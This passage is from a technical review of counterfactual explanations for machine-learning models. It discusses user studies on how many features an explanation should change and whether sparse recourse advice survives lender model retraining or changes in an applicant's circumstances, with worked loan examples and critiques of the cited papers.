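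Neither result is significant by the usual standard (p was below 0.1 but not below 0.05). The methods also differed in how real their houses seemed. In a separate task, students rated this on a scale from 0 to 3, and the new method's houses scored 1.78, the adapted method's 1.50 and actual houses 1.70. The students may therefore have accepted six changes because the result was more believable, and they might have preferred a believable house with three changes.

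### Ratings of 85 counterfactuals

A larger study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), compared people's ratings with the metrics that researchers use in their place. The 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The tables had 22, 16 and 13 features respectively, and the model was a set of decision trees. Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings.

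Across all 85 counterfactuals, the number of changed features was almost unrelated to the average rating, with a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1. Combining it with six other measures didn't predict ratings much better. The best combination reported for predicting satisfaction on the heart data explained a third of the variation in ratings, and most models did worse than guessing the average.

The results differed between datasets. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changes and their total size, correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with satisfaction, sufficient detail and the overall rating. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in this dataset. For obesity, ratings rose with measures such as how many of the model's important features the counterfactual changed, which they interpret as a preference for fuller explanations.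 For heart disease, they found no clear relationship.

These preferences may be backwards. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so lower scores are better. Unless Liedeker and colleagues reversed the scores before the analysis, which they don't mention, a negative correlation means that people were more satisfied with longer explanations. The averages suggest that they didn't reverse them, because understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and would be the worst-rated property if higher scores were better. It would also make sense for people to find explanations with more changes more detailed.

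The near-zero correlation across all the tables doesn't depend on the direction of the scale, but opposite preferences on different tables may have cancelled out. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per table, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

### Choosing between two ways to get a loan

Counting changed features treats all changes as equally hard, but most people would find it easier to ask for a smaller loan than to earn a degree. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people's choices reflect this. Their invented loan applications had five features: income, credit score, education, type of employment and the amount requested. They used a decision tree instead of a neural network for more control over which counterfactuals participants saw.

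In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers each saw 20 refused applications with two counterfactuals apiece. One was closer to the application by the ordinary ℓ1 distance, with each change divided by the feature's range. The other was closer by a distance weighted by the researchers' judgment of how hard each feature is to change. The workers chose the counterfactual with the smaller ordinary distance in 63.81 percent of cases and the sparser one in about 69 percent. These are percentages of choices, although Choudhury and colleagues later describe them as percentages of participants.

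Choudhury and colleagues conclude that ordinary distance and sparsity don't capture preferences well enough. But choosing at random would have given 50 percent, so the workers did lean towards the closer and sparser options. The researchers' set of weights clearly failed, because it predicted choices worse than using no weights. The 69 percent is only mild evidence that people like fewer changes, because the researchers selected the pairs to make the two distances disagree, not to isolate the number of changes, and the sparser option may often have been the easier one too. It also doesn't show how often people would pick the sparsest counterfactual if they could see all the possible ones.

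The workers' comments suggested that the weights had failed because no single set could fit everyone's preferences. One worker would rather move from the private sector to a government job than borrow less. Another ranked credit score second among the five features, while a third ranked it last.

### Personal weights

The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. The distance is

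Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where wᵢ is larger if this person finds feature i harder to change. Suppose an applicant's weights are 0.5 for education, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for the loan amount. She can get the loan by reaching the next level of education, a quarter of the range. Or she can reduce the loan by a fifth of its range and raise her income by a tenth of its range.

| | More education | Smaller loan and higher income |
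|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary distance | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Her weighted distance | 0.125 | 0.04 |

The education option is both sparser and closer by the ordinary distance, but for her it is about three times as hard.

Choudhury and colleagues estimated the weights from choices, using the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each feature a strength β, and the probability that someone would rather change feature i than feature j is

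e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

For example, strengths of 1 and 0 give a probability of 0.73. A stronger preference for changing a feature gives that feature a lower weight in the distance.

The 41 participants, recruited largely through a university and personal contacts, each had two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between two counterfactuals for each of 25 refused applications, and the researchers used these choices to estimate each participant's weights. In the second, they saw 15 new applications, each with one counterfactual that was closer by their own weights and another that was closer by the ordinary distance. They chose the one closer by their own weights 80.2 percent of the time, and only two people chose the other more often. This is good evidence for personal weights, because weights estimated from earlier choices predicted new ones.

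Choudhury and colleagues also looked for limits on how much change people would accept. Whenever a participant chose an option, the interviewer gradually increased its change until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant ruled out raising their income by more than 20 percent because it would mean changing jobs. Another wouldn't aim for a credit score above 780, which would take years of on-time payments.

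Such limits are a problem for very sparse advice, because when only one feature may change, it often has to change a lot, as the 21-year-old applicant's credit history did. People may accept two moderate changes but not one large one.

The third hypothesis was that people prefer round numbers because they take less mental effort. In ten further scenarios, participants chose between an exact value and a rounded one, such as a monthly income of $5,257.29 or $5,500. They chose the rounded value about half the time (50.64 percent), possibly because five features weren't enough to strain anyone's memory. If so, the memory limit can't explain preferences in this study.

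Finally, the researchers combined limits and weights in a model that discards any option beyond a person's limits and predicts that the person will choose the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance. Both options were within the person's limits in only 32 of 369 scenarios, and the model predicted 27 of those 32 choices correctly. The researchers designed the model using data from the same study, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

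### Understanding and ability to act

All the studies so far measured preference. Liedeker and colleagues also asked whether each explanation was understandable, but someone can find an explanation clear and still be unable to predict the model's next decision. Choudhury and colleagues came closest to measuring whether people could act on an explanation, by asking which advice they would be more willing to follow, but the applicants were imaginary and nobody had to raise an income or pay off a debt. Choudhury and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, in which people's willingness to accept advice didn't correlate with its sparsity or proximity.

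Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Warren, Byrne and Keane with more than 330 participants. People predicted more accurately after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing causal explanations or no explanation. Counterfactuals that changed only categorical features were easier to interpret than those that changed both categorical and numerical ones. This evidence doesn't settle how many changes are best, but the kind of change may matter too.

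Liedeker and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer in which people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. This result supports small changes, but it conflicts with the Ulm students' preference for realistic houses. People may not learn the most from the kind of explanation they prefer. However, the task was abstract, so participants had little everyday knowledge to judge realism by, and the closest counterfactual isn't always the one with the fewest changes.

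The choice of data also limits what these experiments can show about sparsity. Choudhury and colleagues used five features partly to avoid overloading participants, and Liedeker and colleagues excluded datasets likely to overwhelm theirs. These precautions are sensible in a user study, but they rule out the conditions in which a short explanation should help most. A reader who can easily follow every change in a table of 13 features may struggle to do so in a table of 536.

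Few user studies have used high-dimensional inputs. Goyal and colleagues' bird lessons didn't compare one marked region with several, and the 18 researchers in the ImageNet study judged only how the pictures looked. None of these experiments shows whether people understand an image classifier better after seeing one changed region, three or ten.

### Counterfactuals made by people

Another approach is to ask people to make counterfactuals themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney and colleagues, 2023) did this in two user studies, using images that a deep-learning system had misclassified, and compared the results with counterfactuals from machine methods. People's counterfactuals were further from the decision boundary and looked like typical examples of the new class. Most machine methods aim only to cross the boundary, where an image may not clearly belong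 to either class. Sun, Chen and colleagues use the findings from these studies to argue against minimal changes.

This suggests that people don't naturally think of the smallest change when they imagine an alternative, and it supports Bender and colleagues' objection to looking for the smallest realistic change. But a larger change doesn't have to involve more ideas. Someone who redraws an ambiguous 9 as a clear 4 may change many pixels but think of it as one change, opening the loop at the top.

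The task may also have encouraged larger edits, because a person correcting a misclassified image wants to show what the right class looks like, and a typical 4 does that well. Someone who wants to know why the network classified the image as a 9 may learn more from the one stroke that changes the decision, since a completely redrawn digit doesn't show which stroke mattered.

The Hammer Lab at Bielefeld University lists Hu-CEMNIST, a 2026 dataset by Kuhl and Artelt of counterfactuals that people made for MNIST digits. Researchers could use it to check whether people change about as many pixels as the 25 that Sadiku and colleagues allowed.

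## Credit decisions: whether sparse advice survives a new model

Some advice, such as raising a credit score, can take years to follow. By then, the lender might have replaced its model or retrained it on newer data. An applicant who followed the old model's advice exactly could be refused again.

This can happen even if the new model is no more accurate than the old one. Several models can make about the same number of errors overall but give different predictions for individual applicants, which researchers call predictive multiplicity or model multiplicity. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) compared how well different kinds of advice keep working across such models. They concluded that their results challenge the common view that advice should be sparse.

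### Sparse advice and advice near real applicants

Pawelczyk and colleagues define a sparse counterfactual as the closest input that the model puts in the desired class, and a data-support counterfactual as the closest such input that could also occur in real data. Both definitions use a distance such as ℓ1 or ℓ2 and don't count how many features change, so "sparse" here means close to the original input.

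In one of their examples, a refused applicant had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times, and eight features of the application could change. Growing Spheres, one of the two "sparse" methods, changed all eight slightly and proposed −0.13 real estate loans. The other, an integer program for linear classifiers, changed only two features, but it proposed one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. The data-support method, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, changed five features, fewer than Growing Spheres, and reduced the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and more than 90 days late to zero.

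Data-support advice can't be closer to the applicant than the closest approved point, because it has to meet an extra condition. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive an upper limit, which is that it costs at most twice as much. Let x be the applicant, s the closest approved point and r the realistic point nearest to s. Going from x to r by way of s can't be shorter than going directly, so

‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖x − s‖ + ‖s − r‖

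The applicant is a real person, so x is itself a realistic point, and r can't be further from s than x is. The last distance is therefore at most ‖x − s‖, and the total is at most 2 · ‖x − s‖.

This proof assumes that the model approves r, which may not be true. Suppose there is a single feature, refused applicants are all near 0, approved ones near 100, and the threshold is 1. The closest point the model would approve is about 1 away from a refused applicant, but the nearest realistic point to it is another refused applicant. Realistic advice would require a change of about 100. The proof also assumes a perfect generator, and Pawelczyk and colleagues expect the extra change to be larger in practice.

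The experiment tested whether advice produced for one model stayed valid for others with error rates within 0.05 of the first model's. The classifiers were linear models and random forests, not neural networks, and some tests applied advice from one type to the other. The data-support advice stayed valid more often in almost every comparison. The exception was the HELOC credit dataset, where it did slightly worse when moved from random forests to linear models. The data-support advice also required larger changes.

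Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much applicants must change, on average, to satisfy two models at once. The bound grows with the difference between the models' scores for applicants whom at least one of them refuses, and this difference can be large even when the models have the same overall accuracy. An upper bound shows only how large the change could be, so the evidence against "sparse" advice comes from the experiment.

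### Few changes or a small margin

Suppose a lender approves applicants if x₁ + x₂ is at least 10, and an applicant is at (6, 2). The advice is to reach (6, 4). While the applicant works on x₂, the lender retrains its model, and the rule becomes x₁ + 0.8 · x₂ ≥ 10. When the applicant reaches (6, 4), they score only 9.2 and are refused again.

| Advice | Features changed | ℓ1 cost | Old score | New score |
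|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9.2 |
| (7, 5) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| (6, 6) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 10.8 |
| (8.4, 2) | 1 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 10 |

If (7, 5) is a typical approved applicant, a data-support method might have recommended that point, which passes under the new rule. Changing only one feature can work too, since moving to (6, 6) covers the same ℓ1 distance and also passes. The advice to reach (6, 4) failed because it stopped exactly at the boundary. For someone who knew both rules in advance, the smallest sufficient change in ℓ1 distance would have been to (8.4, 2), which also changes one feature.

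The advice with two changes has a slightly larger margin under the new rule because it relies less on x₂, whose weight fell. If the weight of x₁ had fallen to 0.8 instead, (6, 6) would have scored 10.8 and (7, 5) would have scored 10.6. Changing more features protects an applicant only if it makes their score depend less on a weight that later falls.

In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the two kinds of advice differed in their distance from the decision boundary, their resemblance to real applicants and probably the number of features they changed. The researchers did not vary any of these alone. Their results are therefore good evidence against stopping at the boundary, but little evidence for or against changing few features.

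The point (7, 5) may still be preferable if no real applicant resembles (6, 6). The training data would then hardly constrain a flexible model at (6, 6), and two neural networks could disagree there even if both classify real applicants well. The example leaves out this risk because it uses a linear rule, which can't behave this way.

### Retrained neural networks

The best evidence on neural networks comes from *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, September 2026), a benchmark of eight counterfactual methods on four tabular datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained networks with two layers of 32 ReLU units, generated counterfactuals for them, and tested the same counterfactuals on changed versions of the networks. They made 25 variants of each original network for each of eight kinds of change, such as retraining from a new random start, drawing a new sample of the training data,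 flipping some labels, changing the number of layers or units, or shifting the weights slightly.

The table shows four of the methods on two of the datasets. The survival rate is the share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all the changed networks. The distance is Wachter and colleagues' weighted ℓ1 distance, averaged over the features.

| Method | HELOC, survival (%) | HELOC, distance | Breast cancer, survival (%) | Breast cancer, distance |
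|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1 | 0.435 | 67.8 | 1.157 |
| APΔS | 94.7 | 0.363 | 58.5 | 0.689 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1 | 0.858 | 94.8 | 1.554 |
| RobX | 100.0 | 0.959 | 99.9 | 1.917 |

RobX makes noisy copies of a candidate and calculates the network's average probability for the desired class across them, minus the standard deviation. If the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a training example that passes the same test. Its counterfactuals almost always remained valid under a new model, but on HELOC they were more than twice as far from the original inputs as those of the 2017 method.

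APΔS makes small random changes to the network's weights and moves a candidate counterfactual until it stays valid under nearly all of them. On HELOC, its counterfactuals were closer to the applicants than those of the 2017 method and survived retraining far more often. A counterfactual can therefore be close and still survive retraining, as long as it has some margin in the right direction. Greater distance alone does not ensure survival, since the nearest real example of the desired class was more than twice as far away as the APΔS counterfactual and survived less often.

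On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of the APΔS counterfactuals survived small shifts in the weights, but only 11 percent survived retraining from a new random start. A likely reason is that APΔS had too small a margin there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the size of its weight changes by giving each network small updates and measuring how far the weights moved, which was about six times farther on HELOC than on the breast cancer data.

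This also limits how useful a formal guarantee is to an applicant. Some methods prove that a counterfactual survives all, or nearly all, small shifts in the weights. But in the benchmark, such shifts changed only 0.95 percent of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining on a new sample of the data changed 4.92 percent. Kostrzewa and Zięba did not measure how many features the counterfactuals changed, so their results don't show whether sparse ones survive less often.

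### Changes in the applicant's circumstances

Advice can also fail if the model stays the same but the applicant's circumstances change, a case Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) study in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*. Their objective adds the number of changed features (ℓ0) to the ℓ1 distance.

They divide the features into C, those the advice changes, and K, those it leaves unchanged. If the advice is to save more, savings belong to C and all other features to K. For each feature, they specify how far bad luck could plausibly move it.

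A setback is a disturbance that moves a feature in C part of the way back to its original value. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that any setback to the best possible counterfactual makes it lose the desired class. Otherwise, the set-back point would be a closer counterfactual, and the first one would not have been the best. In the loan example, a setback of 0.5 turns (6, 4) into (6, 3.5), which does not qualify under the old rule.

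An applicant can always make up for a setback by continuing in the same direction, at an extra ℓ1 cost equal to the size of the setback. The method therefore adds the largest plausible setback to the cost of each option. In one example, a patient has two options that each change a single feature: treating a vitamin deficiency, at a cost of 3 with a possible setback of 2.5, or treating high blood pressure, at a cost of 4 with a possible setback of 1. The totals are 5.5 and 5, so treating the blood pressure becomes the better option.

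Disturbances to the features in K are harder to deal with because the applicant may be unable to reverse them. A rise in inflation, for example, could make a bank stop offering a certain loan, however much the applicant has saved. Checking only the largest disturbance isn't enough, since a smaller one may undo the decision when the largest does not. Virgolin and Fracaros therefore draw 64 random disturbances to these features and calculate the share that leave the new class unchanged. Their search favours counterfactuals for which this share is high.

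Many of the disturbances that nobody can reverse affect features that the applicant could never have changed. Advice with more changes would have to keep those features fixed too, so sparse advice is no more exposed to these disturbances, even though it keeps more features fixed overall. In a dataset on factory workers' productivity, where every feature could change in either direction, every disturbance could be reversed.

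Virgolin and Fracaros tested random forests and neural networks on five datasets. They searched for advice with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions and keeps the best. An ordinary search rarely found robust advice by chance. For neural networks, its result matched that of a search that allowed for both kinds of disturbance in 69 percent of cases on the housing data, 38 percent on the productivity data, and at most 6 percent on the credit, income and reoffending data.

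Ignoring disturbances also raised the total cost of reaching the intended counterfactual. When disturbances occurred, that total was typically 5 to 10 times the original cost, and on the income data it could be more than 100 times. Without disturbances, the cost of following robust advice was between 1 and 7 times that of ordinary advice.

The 5- to 10-fold cost increases are plausible for disturbances to K, because the cost includes the number of changes. If the advice is to change one feature and a disturbance moves five others, the applicant may have to make five more changes. The hundredfold increase is harder to explain, because it came from disturbances to C. By definition, such a disturbance can't be larger than the planned change, so making up for it should at most double the cost. The experiment may have allowed larger disturbances or used a different measure of cost.

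### The cheapest protection against the worst new model

If a lender's future model is unknown, one can look for advice that works under the worst model within some distance of the present one. An earlier method, ROAR, does this by gradient descent. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, instead find the exact optimum for logistic regression and similar models. The quantity they minimise is

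worst-case classification loss + λ · ℓ1 distance

where the worst case covers all models whose weights differ from the present ones by at most α. If α limits the total change to the weights, the worst new model changes only the weight of the feature with the largest absolute value. With d features, each of which could be the largest and could be positive or negative, this leaves 2d ordinary optimisation problems. The algorithm solves them all and returns the best answer.

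Kyaw and colleagues state that the same shortcut works for other limits, including one on the ℓ2 distance between the old and new weights, but it fails for the ℓ2 limit. For an applicant at (3, 4), changing one weight under that limit lowers the score by at most 4α, while changing both lowers it by up to 5α. The paper's experiments use the limit on the total change, for which the shortcut is correct.

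In the loan example, suppose the weights may change by up to 0.2 in total and the threshold stays at 10. The smallest safe change to the applicant's features raises only x₂, by 3.2, to reach (6, 5.2). The score there is 11.2, and the worst new model lowers it by 0.2 · 6 = 1.2, so the applicant still passes. If the weights may change by up to 0.4, the smallest safe change raises both features to reach (6.25, 6.25), a total change of 4.5. Changing only x₂ would require an increase of 4.67. Protecting against a larger change in the model can therefore justify changing a second feature, although here that reduces the total change by only 0.17.

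In the experiments too, all the methods changed more features when α was larger. Kyaw and colleagues counted a feature as changed if it moved by at least 0.01. They also lowered λ, which makes distance matter less. None of the methods penalises the number of changes, so λ affects sparsity only through the ℓ1 distance. As λ became very small, ROAR seemed to change every feature. Kyaw and colleagues' algorithm and an earlier one, which is optimal when the change to each weight is limited, changed no additional features on a table of small business loans and one or two more on a table of German loan applicants.

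The earlier algorithm changes one feature at a time, starting with the most influential one under the worst-case model, and stops when no further change helps, so it leaves most features alone. ROAR adjusts all the features at every step. Many of its changes therefore resulted from its search method and weren't needed for robustness.

These counts are for logistic regression. For neural networks, both optimal algorithms first approximate the network near the applicant with a linear model, so they no longer guarantee the best answer. Kyaw and colleagues' algorithm still achieved a lower combined loss and cost than ROAR. However, on the business loans with α at 0.5, no method found advice that always survived the worst new model.

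### Advice for seven models at once

In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (May 2026), Tan, Guo and colleagues return to the idea of staying close to real data. They trained seven classifiers, including two neural networks, on each dataset and looked for counterfactuals that would get the desired outcome from as many of the classifiers as possible.

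The DensityFlow method trains a helper network to recognise the real classes and an extra class of random noise. The network's score for the target class minus its score for noise indicates how dense real examples of that class are at a given point. A second network moves the applicant's record gradually towards the target class. Its training rewards validity and penalises long movements and low-density endpoints, much as S-CFE's plausibility terms do for digits.

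On the Adult census data, classifiers accepted an average of 90.1 percent of DensityFlow's counterfactuals, compared with 75.2 percent for the best of four rivals. DensityFlow's counterfactuals were also the closest by ℓ2 distance. It had the highest acceptance rate on two of the other three real datasets, but on HELOC the rival BetaRCE did slightly better, with 76.5 percent against 75.7.

Without the density term, validity fell on all four datasets, for example from 90.1 to 81.5 percent on Adult. Part of the term's benefit may come from moving counterfactuals further past the decision boundary, because both validity and distance fell when Tan and colleagues used very little noise in training. But they found that the classifiers disagreed more where the density score was low, which supports the concern about a point like (6, 6) with no real applicants nearby.

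*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes another generator trained to satisfy several models. Users choose the margin by setting the minimum average probability that the models must assign to the desired class.

DensityFlow has no mechanism for keeping a feature at its original value, and Tan and colleagues didn't count how many features it changed. Only two of the five main studies considered the number of changes at all:

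| Study | What changes | Classifiers | Features | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | model | linear models, random forests | 10 and 23 | not counted |
| Virgolin and Fracaros | applicant's circumstances | random forests, neural networks | 10 to 20 | part of the objective |
| Kyaw and colleagues | model | logistic regression, neural networks | 7 and 28 | counted afterwards |
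| Tan and colleagues | model | seven types, two of them neural networks | 4 to 23 | not counted |
| Kostrzewa and Zięba | model | neural networks | 8 to 30 | not counted |

None of the tables has more than 30 features. Tan and colleagues expect their density score to be hard to extend to very high-dimensional data. They suggest selecting the most predictive features first, but warn that the discarded features may depend on the ones the advice changes. For example, advice that changes the pH of a liquid without adjusting its conductivity could describe a liquid that doesn't exist.
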